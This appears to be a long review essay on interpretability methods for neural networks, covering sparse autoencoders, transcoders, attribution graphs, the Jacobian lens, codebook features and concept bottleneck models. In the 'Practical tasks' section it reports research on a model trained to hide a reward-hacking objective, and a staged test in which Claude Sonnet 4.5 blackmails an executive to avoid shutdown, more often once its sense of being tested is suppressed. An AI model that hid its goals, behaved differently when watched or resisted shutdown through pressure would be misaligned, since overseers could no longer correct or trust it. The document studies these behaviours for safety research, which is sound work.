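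Bussmann and colleagues trained their autoencoders on a billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text, using hidden states from two small language models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. Some inputs used a single feature and others used more than 80. At the same average number of active features, BatchTopK rebuilt hidden states more accurately than top-k on both models.

The results on Gemma also show that lower reconstruction error doesn't guarantee better predictions. The team compared BatchTopK with JumpReLU, which learns a separate threshold for each feature using a straight-through estimator. BatchTopK had the lower reconstruction error at all three levels of sparsity. But when the team put the reconstructed hidden states back into the model, its next-token predictions suffered more with BatchTopK at two of the three levels. This can happen because errors of the same length can affect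 predictions very differently, depending on their direction.

### Transcoders

A sparse autoencoder shows which features are in a hidden state, but not how the network computed them. Transformers, the standard language models, alternate between attention blocks, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) blocks, which apply a layer of units to each token separately. Every block adds its output to a running hidden state. Features are hard to trace through an MLP block because each one passes through many polysemantic units at once.

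A transcoder replaces the block's computation with one that is easier to follow. It learns to predict the block's output from its input, using a wider layer in which only a few features are active. A sparse autoencoder, by contrast, only reconstructs the result of a computation. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* reports training transcoders on language models with 120 million to 1.4 billion weights, where they did at least as well as sparse autoencoders on sparsity, faithfulness and human interpretability.

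With transcoders, the direct effect of one feature on another can be calculated with simple arithmetic. Suppose an early feature has a strength of 2 and writes in the direction (0.6, 0.8), and a later feature reads the hidden state with weights (1, 0.5). The early feature then adds 2 × (0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 2 to the later feature's input. The later feature turns on if its total input exceeds its threshold.

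### Attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built on this with cross-layer transcoders. Each feature reads the hidden state at one layer and can contribute to the output of the MLP block in that layer and every later one. Their largest transcoder for an 18-layer test model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token.

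They then replaced all the MLP blocks in the 18-layer model with transcoder features. The modified model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. The match on ordinary text is probably higher, because the team tested only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Still, matching on only half of these prompts makes the modified model a poor substitute for the original.

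To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the transcoder's error back at every layer and hold fixed which earlier tokens the attention blocks draw on. These changes guarantee that the patched version reproduces the model's output exactly, so the match is no evidence that the features are right.

An attribution graph maps this patched version. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the possible outputs, and its edges are the contributions described above. In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph shows separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", through features that promote their first letters, to a feature for the output "DAG".

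The full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so the team prunes it, which makes it smaller but less complete. The completeness score is the share of the input to important nodes that comes from features and tokens instead of errors. For another acronym, the score fell from 0.87 with 236 nodes to 0.70 with 55.

The team tested whether the real model works as the graph suggests by changing features in the real model. The predicted influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching the first one off. They also compared how a change spreads through the patched version and through the real model. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the discrepancies compounded over further layers, so the graphs are more reliable for short steps than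 for long chains.

Cross-layer features can also hide steps. In the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained one layer at a time produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, and the cross-layer version collapsed this chain into features at layer 1. That makes the graph easier to read. But Ameisen and colleagues saw Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other in the layer-by-layer version. They acknowledge that the cross-layer graph is unfaithful if the real model does this too.

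### The Jacobian lens

The strongest recent evidence from large models comes from a method that doesn't train a translator at all. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start from the words that a model can output. For each layer $\ell$, they measure how a small change in the hidden state $h_\ell$ at token $t$ would change the final hidden state at that token and later ones, and average the result over 1,000 prompts:

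$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t$$

Multiplying $J_\ell$ by the matrix that turns final hidden states into word scores gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary, so every direction is named by its token. If a hidden state extends far along the "spider" direction, the model is more likely, on average across contexts, to output "spider" now or later. Averaging separates this general tendency from a hidden state's effect in a single prompt.

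Only about 25 of these directions are meaningfully active at a time in the middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the set of hidden states that can be made by combining so few directions. The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the model's hidden states, after subtracting what the same number of random directions would explain.

That small part affects the model's answers. The prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" never mentions a spider, but the "spider" direction is active in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the amounts along "spider" and "ant", the model's output changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps made the expected new answer the most likely output in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

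The researchers chose directions for their effect on outputs, so a sceptic could object that finding such an effect is circular. To partly address this, they represented each intermediate concept without using the lens, by averaging the hidden states over prompts that imply the concept and subtracting the average for all concepts. They then split each representation into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part carried roughly 10–15% of the variance, yet swapping it changed the answer as expected in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, and in only 6% when they held the J-space part fixed. The split still depends on the lens, so some of the J-space part's advantage is built in, but that alone seems unlikely to produce a gap this large.

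Other tasks barely use the J-space. When the researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space, the model named French as the language and Victor Hugo as a famous author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Removing the ten strongest directions at each token, over a wide band of layers, reduced accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero but barely affected sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions.

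So the lens reads a part of the hidden state that matters for multi-step reasoning, and misses most of what keeps the model fluent. Even there, it can only show single-token concepts, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate entries. Its lists also don't show how concepts are related, such as "spider", "legs" and "eight". Some lists make no sense to the researchers, and in the first third of the layers nearly all of them are unreadable. The main results come from Anthropic's own models, although Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open one.

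(The "global workspace" in the title is a theory from neuroscience, in which many brain processes share a small common store of information. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the J-space plays a similar functional role and take no position on whether models have experiences.)

### What the translation leaves out

Every translation of this kind has errors. Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoders had an average reconstruction error of 11.5% on the 18-layer model and 21.7% on Claude 3.5 Haiku. These errors appear in the graphs as nodes that influence other nodes but have no explanation. The graph is often still useful, but it can fail on unusual inputs meant to get round a safeguard, where a reader would most want an explanation. When the team gave the model a request for malware written in scrambled capitals and misspellings, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, and nobody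 could trace why the model refused.

Larger transcoders are the usual answer to this error, and so far they have reduced it, but they also create new problems. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all twelve. They found none, because the transcoder had split the concept into narrower ones, and larger transcoders split concepts more finely. Larger transcoders were also slightly worse at predicting the direction in which changing one layer would shift later layers, and considerably worse at predicting the size of the shift.

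Size won't help with attention either. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph correctly attributes this to the earlier "Sally" but leaves out the interesting part, that the model drew on that word because it had followed "Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues say their graphs are essentially useless in many such cases, and suggest extending the method to attention blocks.

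Even a feature that exists and is active can be mislabeled. The team could check every possible input for two-digit addition, and they found that a feature they had labeled "the sum ends in 5" actually meant "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". Few other topics allow such a check.

### Different runs and random networks

If sparse autoencoders found the features that a model really uses, two trained on the same hidden states should find the same features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random starting weights between runs. Autoencoders with about 131,000 features, trained on the open language model Llama 3 8B, shared only around 30% of their features. Barez and colleagues also list instability between runs among the failure modes of sparse autoencoders.

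The example with P, Q and R shows how this can happen. One run might learn R, another might learn P and Q, and both would rebuild the hidden state well. Paulo and Belrose conclude that people should treat the features as one useful way to divide up a hidden state, rather than as a complete list of what the model uses. This is a reasonable defence of the tool, but it means that people can't infer a missing concept from a missing feature. Anyone hoping to certify that a model has no "deception" feature would need to rely on that inference. The Jacobian lens avoids the problem because researchers compute its directions from the model instead of training them from a random start, but it covers only single words.

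In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights. An automated scoring method rated the features about as interpretable as those from trained models, even though these transformers had learned nothing. This is probably because text itself has structure. Even a random network preserves information about which word it received, so a feature that responds to one word is easy to describe.

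This undermines scores based on descriptions more than it undermines tests that change a feature and observe the result. Miao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran such tests in *Features Emerge as Discrete States*, using a network that compresses and rebuilds 3D shapes. Many of the features in their BatchTopK autoencoder matched bands of positions along one axis, which could have happened simply because nearby points have similar hidden states. But when they removed one such feature, parts of the rebuilt shapes vanished and reappeared elsewhere, and when they replaced one position feature with another, parts moved into the other feature's region with their form intact. These effects would be unlikely if the features were only accidentally correlated with position.

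### Practical tasks

Good features should also be useful for practical tasks. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested this in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* by trying to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompts that weren't in the training data. Detectors built on sparse autoencoder features did worse than a linear probe, which is a single direction fitted to labelled examples of the hidden state. The team then moved effort away from sparse autoencoders.

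The result counts seriously against sparse autoencoders, but less against the broader idea of translating a dense model afterwards, since a linear probe also extracts information from a finished model without changing it. Defenders of sparse autoencoders point out that a probe needs labelled examples, so it can only find what somebody already thought to look for. A method that lists features without labels might find something unexpected.

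Gurnee and colleagues found some support for this in a model that other researchers had trained to exploit biases in reward models (the programs that score answers during training) and to hide this. At the start of its responses, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the 25 top-ranked words, even for questions such as "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared for a comparison model without the hidden objective. However, the researchers already knew the objective when they counted those two words.

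A more informative case was a staged scenario in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens. When the researchers removed the directions for these and similar words, the share of runs in which the model wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%. Blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 runs to 13. The lens therefore helped the researchers discover that the original test had made the model look somewhat safer than it was.

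### Replacing the original model

In small networks, it already seems possible to replace hidden states with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions without losing accuracy. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks for Tabular Data* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) trained networks to predict people's income brackets and whether customers would leave a bank. It then fitted a sparse autoencoder to the last hidden layer, froze both, and retrained only the final decision layer to use the reconstructed hidden states. Accuracy went from 82.4% to 82.3% on the income task and from 85.7% to 86.1% on the bank task.

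This evidence is weaker than it looks. The last hidden layer of the income network has only 7 units, and an average of 8 features were active at once, so the features hardly had to compress anything. Retraining the decision layer could also have made up for errors in the translation. The names are incomplete too. For example, the description "aged 26 or under, with an education level of 12 or below" covers 73% of the people who strongly activate that feature. The layers that compute these features are also no more readable than before.

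Even a simplified model that matches the original perfectly on familiar data might not match it on new data. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues trained transformers on balanced brackets and on code completion, then simplified the hidden states by keeping only a few directions or by grouping similar states together. The simplified models matched the originals well on data like the training data, but less well on systematically different data. Sometimes the simplified model failed on new data that the original handled, and sometimes it did better than the original, which is just as misleading for someone trying to predict the original's mistakes.

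Friedman and colleagues tested older ways of simplifying a network, so their results don't apply directly to transcoders. But Ameisen and colleagues accept that their transcoders could have the same problem, since a transcoder with no error on its training data might still have learned a different function from the model's. They hope that varied training data and the requirement to match every layer make this less likely, but the scrambled malware request suggests that the problem remains.

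A convincing replacement would have to behave like the original on inputs unlike the translator's training data, with the rest of the model unchanged, and use few enough active features for a person to follow. Matching the original on half of moderately uncertain tokens falls far short of this, though a better translator might succeed. Until then, the dense model keeps its full capability, but people trying to understand it have only a partial account.

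## Build discrete features into the network: learned codes and named concepts

The best argument for building readable features into the network is that the explanation would be part of the computation, so there would be no doubt about whether the two match. If a layer can pass on only a few items from a fixed list, later layers receive only those items from it. Anyone who knows which items were active therefore knows the layer's whole output, with no reconstruction error.

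Items that are either on or off also leave less room for hidden information, because an item that is off contributes exactly zero. In a dense hidden state, weak activations can carry information that a reader who looks only at the strong ones will miss.

None of this guarantees that the network will still perform well, or that the items will mean anything to a person. Some researchers let the network learn its own items, then work out what they mean. Others choose named concepts in advance and train the network to use them.

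### How codebook features work

Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, ran an early test of learned codes in language models with at most 410 million weights. They took trained transformers and added a codebook, usually with 10,000 codes, to each attention head (one of several parallel parts of an attention block), each MLP block, or both.

The codebook compares the output $a$ of the head or block with every code $c_i$ by cosine similarity, which depends on direction and ignores length:

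$$\mathrm{sim}(a,c_i)=\frac{a\cdot c_i}{|a|\,|c_i|}$$

The codebook then picks the $k$ codes most similar to $a$ and passes on their sum in place of $a$. Suppose $a$ is (3, 4) and the codes are (1, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1). Their similarities to $a$ are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.99. With $k = 2$, the codebook picks the last two and passes on (0, 2) + (1, 1) = (1, 3). Doubling $a$ would give the same result, because a code has no adjustable strength. This makes the features discrete as well as sparse.

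Tamkin and colleagues then trained the whole model further with two losses added together:

$$L=L_{\text{prediction}}+\lambda\,\mathrm{MSE}\big(C(a),\,\mathrm{sg}(a)\big)$$

The prediction loss is the usual next-token loss. The other term is the mean squared difference between the codebook's output $C(a)$ and its input, with $\lambda$ set to 1. Without this term, codes can keep growing until training becomes unstable, because cosine similarity ignores length. In the example, the term pulls the sum (1, 3) towards (3, 4). The stop-gradient sg restricts its effect to the codes, since letting it change the rest of the network too would have damaged the model's abilities. The prediction loss does change the rest of the network, using a straight-through estimator to carry its gradient past the choice of codes.

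The network therefore adapts to its codebooks, which matters because fitting codes to a frozen network gave much worse predictions. But the adapted network is a new model, so what people learn from reading it may not be true of the original.

Choosing 8 codes out of 10,000 can convey at most 91 bits, which is a severe restriction. An attention head in the 410-million-weight model normally outputs 64 numbers, which take up 1,024 bits at the usual 16 bits each.

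### Finding the states of a known machine

It is hard to check whether a code has the right meaning in ordinary text, because nobody has a full list of the features a language model should have. Tamkin and colleagues therefore began with sequences from a simple machine with 100 states, numbered 00 to 99. From each state, the machine moves at random to one of ten permitted next states. They trained a four-layer transformer to predict the sequences one digit at a time.

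Each MLP block in this transformer outputs only 128 numbers, but there are 100 states to represent, plus 686 possible combinations of a state and the digit after it. With one code active per codebook, the team found some codes that stood for single states and others that stood for these combinations. For example, one code in the third layer was active on the 0 of state 40.

The codes detected states with an average precision of 97.1%, meaning that when a code was active, the right state was present 97.1% of the time on average. The team compared each code with the best single neuron, using a threshold at which the neuron detected the same share of the state's occurrences. Those neurons had an average precision of 70.5%.

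The codes also affected the model's predictions. When the researchers replaced the active codes in the MLP blocks with those of another state, the predictions shifted almost entirely to what would follow that state. Replacing the code in just one block had a much smaller effect, so the model stores a state across several blocks.

Some codes were harder to name. In later layers, several states often shared a code, typically when similar digits tended to follow them. Such a code may represent a prediction of what comes next more than a state. Other codes fitted no pattern the researchers could see.

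The model that gave the 97.1% precision was also weak. Without codebooks, 96.8% of the moves the transformer generated were ones the machine permits. With one active code per codebook in both attention heads and MLP blocks, as in the 97.1% version, this fell to 63.7%. Getting back to 95.8% took 128 active codes per codebook, which would be much harder for a reader to follow than one. Codebooks on the attention heads alone barely lowered the share of permitted moves (to 96.4%), but they leave the MLP blocks dense.

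### What codebooks cost a language model

On Wikipedia articles from a dataset called WikiText-103, the cost depended on where the codebooks were and how many codes could be active:

| Model | Next-token accuracy |
|---|---|
| 410 million weights, no codebooks | 50.52% |
| 160 million weights, no codebooks | 46.75% |
| 410 million, 8 codes per attention head | 46.68% |
| 410 million, 64 codes per attention head | 48.44% |
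| 410 million, 100 codes per MLP block | 42.47% |
| 410 million, MLP output in 16 parts with 64 codes each | 48.46% |

With 8 codes per head, the larger model was about as accurate as an ordinary model less than half its size, so a developer would lose most of the accuracy gained from the extra size. Tamkin and colleagues call the degradation modest, which is fair for such a tight restriction. On simple children's stories, a one-layer model lost less. Its accuracy fell from 59.3% to 57.9% with 8 codes per head, and didn't fall with 100 codes in its MLP block.

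The team went on to interpret the version with 8 codes per head. The model has 16 heads in each of 24 layers, so 3,072 codes are active for every token. Its MLP blocks have no codebooks, so the best argument for building features in applies only to the outputs of the attention heads. How a head computes its codes is still as hard to read as before.

Many codes seemed to have simple meanings, such as months after a preposition, years in the 2000s, or names beginning with B. To check this, the researchers picked codes that looked simple and wrote text patterns for what each seemed to detect. The codes matched the patterns with over 30% higher precision, on average, than the best neurons. The researchers acknowledge that writing the patterns to fit the codes favours the codes, and they tried to offset this by searching every neuron in the network for the one that best matched each pattern.

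Naming a code after the word where it is active can also be misleading. In the children's-story model, a code for fighting could be active on "the" but not on "quarrel" beside it. The researchers suspect that the network stores information at nearby tokens and retrieves it later through attention.

### Steering, unused codes and speed

If codes are part of the computation, switching them on should change the text the model generates. The team looked for codes that were active on more than half the tokens of some passage and kept those that seemed to follow a topic. They switched these codes on at every token the model generated. In each affected head, they replaced either the least similar of the eight active codes or all eight.

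| Topic | Texts on the topic before | One code replaced per head | All eight replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football | 7.5% | 47.5% | 95% |
| Video games | 2.5% | 55% | 75% |
| Films | 27.5% | 42.5% | 90% |
| Songs | 20% | 32.5% | 85% |

These effects are large and required no search for the right strength, which is usually necessary when steering a dense model by adding a direction. But a text counted as being about football if it contained a word such as "stadium", "player" or "league", so the scores don't measure whether it made sense. One steered text began with a war "fought in its first forty years" and moved on to an American football conference. The percentages are all multiples of 2.5, which suggests about 40 texts per condition.

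Most codes in the state-machine model were never active in testing. The MLP codebook in its first layer used 11 of its 10,000 codes, roughly one for each digit, and no codebook used more than 3,071. The unused codes don't make the model harder to interpret, since they need no explanation. They may help during training, because models that started with fewer codes were less accurate.

Comparing every output with 10,000 codes also takes time. Codebooks slowed generation by 34% to 69%, depending on the model's size and whether it used a fast search method to find the nearest codes. The 410-million-weight model slowed from 14.8 tokens per second to 7.2 with the fast search and 4.6 without it.

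### Concept bottleneck models

Someone still has to work out what each code means. Concept bottleneck models avoid this by starting from concepts that people have chosen. A concept predictor estimates which concepts are present in the input, and a label predictor uses only those estimates to give the answer. In CUB, a collection of bird photographs that researchers often use with these models, the concepts are 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as black wings, and the answer is one of 200 species.

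People can also correct such a model. If a radiologist sees bone spurs that the model missed, she can set that concept to 1, and the label predictor will use her value. Researchers call this an intervention. They also use interventions to test whether a model uses its concepts as people do. If it does, it should get more answers right as people correct more concepts.

A model's concepts can be soft or hard. Soft concepts are probabilities, so the label predictor might receive 0.8 for "black wings". Hard concepts are 0 or 1, so the predictor would receive 1 instead.

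There is a separate choice about training. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes three methods, which Koh and colleagues set out in 2020. In independent training, both predictors learn from the true concept labels and neither sees the other's output. In sequential training, the concept predictor learns first, and the label predictor then learns from its estimates. In joint training, they learn together by minimising

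$$L=\lambda\,L_{\text{concepts}}+L_{\text{label}}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts count. With $\lambda$ at 0, this is an ordinary network whose middle layer happens to have concept names written on it.

### How a probability can carry the answer

Soft concepts have a serious weakness called leakage, in which a concept passes on information that its name doesn't cover. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy. One concept might be "high-grade tumour", meaning the cells look aggressive, but the right treatment may depend on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't among the concepts.

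Suppose that the treatment depends only on spread, that the biopsy images contain faint signs of it, and that all four cases below are equally common. Joint training could then produce these probabilities:

| High-grade tumour | Cancer has spread | Soft concept | Hard concept | Right treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.95 | 1 | Drugs |
| Yes | No | 0.70 | 1 | Surgery |
| No | Yes | 0.30 | 0 | Drugs |
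| No | No | 0.05 | 0 | Surgery |

With a cut-off at 0.5, the model classifies the tumour's grade correctly every time, so its concept accuracy is perfect. But the label predictor can learn that 0.95 and 0.30 mean drugs, while 0.70 and 0.05 mean surgery. The grade has no bearing on the treatment here, but its probability is enough to choose the right treatment in every case. A doctor who reads "high-grade tumour: 70%" will take the number as a degree of confidence and can't see that it also means the tumour hasn't spread.

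Interventions fail too. For the patient in the second row, a doctor might confirm that the tumour is high-grade and change 0.70 to 1. The nearest value that the label predictor has learned is 0.95, so it will probably switch from surgery, the correct recommendation, to drugs.

Rounding removes this problem, because 0.95 and 0.70 both become 1. The label predictor then has only the grade and can do no better than chance. This fairly reflects that the named concept carries no information about the treatment, but it doesn't help the patient.

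### Leakage without joint training

Joint training encourages the concept predictor to encode extra information in its probabilities, but this leakage can occur even when the predictor is trained before it has any contact with the task. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues showed this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021). They trained a predictor for two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on handwritten digits from which they had removed all the fours and fives. Both concepts were therefore always false and couldn't help with any task. A label predictor that received the concept probabilities still predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 69% accuracy, where chance was 50%.

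This happens because a probability reflects how close an input is to the boundary of a concept. Some digits look more like a 4 than others, so even very low probabilities help sort them. The probability of "is a 4" correlated at −0.72 with the direction in which the images varied most, and that direction alone predicted odd or even with 86% accuracy.

Joint training made the effect much stronger. In another test, the label depended on whether at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the model had concepts for only two of the numbers. A network given the true values of those two reached an AUC (the chance of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one) of 0.875, the highest possible from those values. The jointly trained bottleneck scored 0.999, so it must have passed on information about the third number.

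Adding an unnamed unit to hold the missing concept didn't fix this. The extra unit only sometimes matched the concept, and it also picked up information about the two named concepts. Forcing the concepts to be uncorrelated failed as well, since two quantities can be uncorrelated and still contain information about each other.

### How researchers measure leakage

Concept accuracy can't reveal leakage, as the biopsy example shows. Most newer measures instead use mutual information, which is how many bits knowing one quantity tells you about another. Parisini and colleagues compare how much the model's concept $\hat c_i$ reveals about the label $y$ with how much the true concept $c_i$ reveals:

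$$\mathrm{CTL}_i=\max\left(0,\;\frac{I(\hat c_i,y)-I(c_i,y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

CTL stands for concepts-task leakage, and $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the label. In the biopsy example, that uncertainty is 1 bit. The true grade reveals none of it and the soft concept reveals all of it, so the score is 1. With the hard concept, the score is 0. A similar score for interconcept leakage measures how much more the model's concepts reveal about one another than the true concepts do.

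The researchers found large differences between models with the same ordinary scores. Two models trained on images of coloured 3D shapes both had perfect accuracy on the concepts and on the task. When the researchers set every concept to its true value, one model still had perfect task accuracy, but the other scored 67 points below what a label predictor trained on true concepts can reach. Their training differed only in how much weight the concepts had in the loss.

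Across eight versions of their datasets, CTL scores correlated with the damage done by such interventions at 0.49 to 0.84, while the correlations for an older score ranged from −0.06 to 0.82. This is decent support for CTL, although Parisini and colleagues describe intervention results as a coarse test that can miss leakage. They also found that giving concepts more weight in training reduced leakage but never eliminated it, and that removing some concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons.

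Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, look at all the concepts together. They ask how much the model's concepts reveal about the label to someone who already knows the true ones:

$$I(y;\hat c\mid c)=H(y\mid c)-H(y\mid \hat c,c)$$

They estimate this by training one classifier on the true concepts and another on both sets, then comparing how uncertain their predictions are. On artificial data with controlled leakage, the estimates mostly rose and fell as expected. A few were negative, which is impossible for the real quantity, so small values aren't reliable. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) uses nearly the same formula but compares soft concepts with hard ones.

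Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested whether the model kept particular facts it should have left out. One of their datasets, MPI3D, has pictures of objects on a robot arm, and the arm's horizontal position wasn't among the concepts. The numbers behind the model's concepts removed 28% of the uncertainty about that position, compared with 35% for an ordinary network. For the arm's vertical position, which didn't matter for the task, the figures were 7% and 11%. On the bird photographs, the concept model kept as much extra information as the ordinary network. The paper's title exaggerates only a little, because joint training requires each concept to be predictable from its number but never requires the number to contain nothing else.

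### What hard concepts cost

Almudévar and colleagues also compared the accuracy of several designs after leaving some concepts out of each dataset. The autoregressive and stochastic variants pass hard concepts forward and account for how concepts occur together. The minimal variant keeps its concepts continuous but penalizes any information beyond the concept itself. Its figures are for the strongest penalty they tried.

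| Dataset | Ordinary soft model | Hard, autoregressive | Hard, stochastic | Continuous, minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (objects on a robot arm) | 99.9% | 24.2% | 24.2% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (coloured shapes) | 100% | 29.7% | 29.7% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 73.8% | 68.9% | 62.3% | 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 77.6% | 75.5% | 73.5% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 91.1% | 89.9% | 91.8% | 88.7% |

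Using hard concepts lowers accuracy by anywhere from 0 to 76 points. The largest losses are on the two datasets where the chosen concepts are of little use for predicting the answer. The soft model's 99.9% accuracy there is a reason to distrust its explanations, because the concepts it displays can't account for that accuracy.

On the first two datasets, most of the accuracy loss seems to come from excluding information that the concepts don't cover, and little of it from rounding. The minimal variant's concepts can take any value, yet it lost almost exactly as much accuracy there as the hard models, and it retained no measurable extra information. CIFAR-10 is less informative because even the strongest penalty left most of the extra information in place.

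Parisini and colleagues measured the accuracy ceiling directly by training label predictors on true concepts. With complete lists of concepts, accuracy was 100% or very close to it on all five datasets. After they removed a large share of the concepts, it fell to between 66% and 84%. Even with a flawless concept predictor, a hard model could not exceed these accuracies. They advise running this check before building a model, and looking for more concepts or abandoning the concept-based approach if the ceiling is too low.

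### Can hard concepts leak?

Parisini and colleagues say that hard, independently trained models by definition cannot leak, because the concept predictor never learns from the task and rounding removes any extra information in its probabilities. Their leakage scores for such models were close to zero on every dataset. But they used these models to check the scores on the assumption that the models don't leak, so the result mainly shows that the measure agrees with the definition.

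It matters that they require both hard concepts and independent training. In the example of the digits with no fours, the true value of "is a 4" is always 0, but a hard predictor may mistake some nines for fours. When it outputs 1, the digit is probably a nine, and therefore odd. With sequential training, the label predictor could learn to use these mistakes, so information would leak even though the concept is always 0 or 1. Independent training prevents this because the label predictor trains only on the true value, which never changes.

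Mahinpei and colleagues created hard concepts with no meaning, each recording only which side of a random boundary an image falls on. On simple data such as handwritten digits, even a modest number of these concepts captured more about the images than one might expect. They conclude that leakage may always be an issue, whatever form the concepts take. Makonnen and colleagues cite them for the claim that hard concepts leak, though less than soft ones.

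The disagreement is partly about what "leakage" means. Ten yes-or-no concepts can sort inputs into as many as 1,024 groups, and a label predictor can learn which label suits each group. But the true values of the random concepts would work just as well, so by Parisini and colleagues' definition nothing has leaked. Mahinpei and colleagues' result still shows that good accuracy with hard concepts doesn't prove that the concepts are relevant to the task.

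Almudévar and colleagues found about as much extra information in the autoregressive hard model as in the soft one (both 28% for the arm's horizontal position). This seems to contradict the claim as well, but they measured the continuous values inside the model before rounding, and the label predictor receives only the rounded values. What rounding removes therefore doesn't affect the predicted label, though the continuous values could mislead people who study them.

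The claim therefore holds in a narrow sense. In a hard model with independent training, each concept passes only a yes or no to the label predictor, which can't learn to use that value as a code for something else. The concept predictor can still make mistakes, or reach the correct answer from the wrong evidence, such as using the background to identify a bird's wings.

### The case for allowing some leakage

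Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that trying to remove leakage is a mistake. Real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, because labels are expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a task will need. A model that must tell reptiles from other animals without a concept for scales has to get that information another way or be less accurate. On the bird photographs, independently trained models lost more accuracy than jointly trained ones as he removed concepts. He calls leakage benign if the model stays accurate and still responds properly to corrections, and he proposes training models to predict well when people have corrected all the concepts.

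He also argues that removing leakage doesn't fix the explanation, since an incomplete list of concepts can never fully explain a model's predictions. This seems wrong for hard models. The concepts completely determine their predictions, though these may be poor because a short list of concepts can't explain the right answer.

Good responses to corrections may not show that leakage is benign. Espinosa Zarlenga and others introduced concept embedding models in 2022, which represent each concept by a pair of vectors instead of one number. These models often match ordinary networks in accuracy and can respond well to corrections. But Parisini and colleagues point to an earlier result in which removing up to 90% of the bird concepts left the accuracy of such models essentially unchanged. If accuracy hardly depends on how many concepts the model has, the concepts can't be the main reason for its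 answers.

Parisini and colleagues also found that these models can do well on corrections without using concepts as people would. Each concept has one vector for "present" and one for "absent", and a correction selects the right one. On two of five datasets, training with such corrections led the model to put more information about the answer in whichever vector would be right for that input. A correction then improves the answer partly by selecting the more informative vector. Training for accuracy after corrections, as Espinosa Zarlenga proposes, could plausibly encourage the same behavior.

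His position makes sense if the goal is an accurate model that experts can adjust, but it is much weaker if the displayed concepts are meant to be the reasons for the answer, which was the original purpose of putting them in the middle of the network. In the biopsy example, a doctor would probably be better off with a model that flags the need for information about whether the cancer has spread.

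### Classes made of five features

*QPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) keeps an image classifier's features continuous but makes the description of each class discrete. For the 200 bird species, the model has 50 features, and each species uses exactly five of them. A species' score is the sum of the strengths of its five features, with no other weights to interpret. Since each feature serves an average of 20 species, it can't simply be a detector for one of them.

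Comparing two classes is then easy. The model's Rottweiler and Doberman classes differ only in a feature for the head, so their shared features cancel out and the choice between them depends on the head feature.

The training method also avoids most of the trouble that discrete choices cause in training, because gradients never have to pass through one. The team first trains an ordinary network with 2,048 features. A separate optimisation program then selects 50 of them and assigns five to each class, favouring features that are associated with the class and differ from one another. No two classes may have the same five. The assignment then stays fixed while ordinary gradient descent adapts the features to it.

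Norrenbrock and colleagues report better accuracy than earlier models with similarly compact descriptions, though their model is still less accurate than ordinary networks. Saying that the model "uses these five features" describes exactly how it scores a species. But the 50 features don't come with names, so people still have to work out what each one detects. A deep network that is no easier to read than usual computes the features' strengths, and a strength of 0.4 is no easier to interpret here than in a sparse autoencoder.

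## Build the network with few connections

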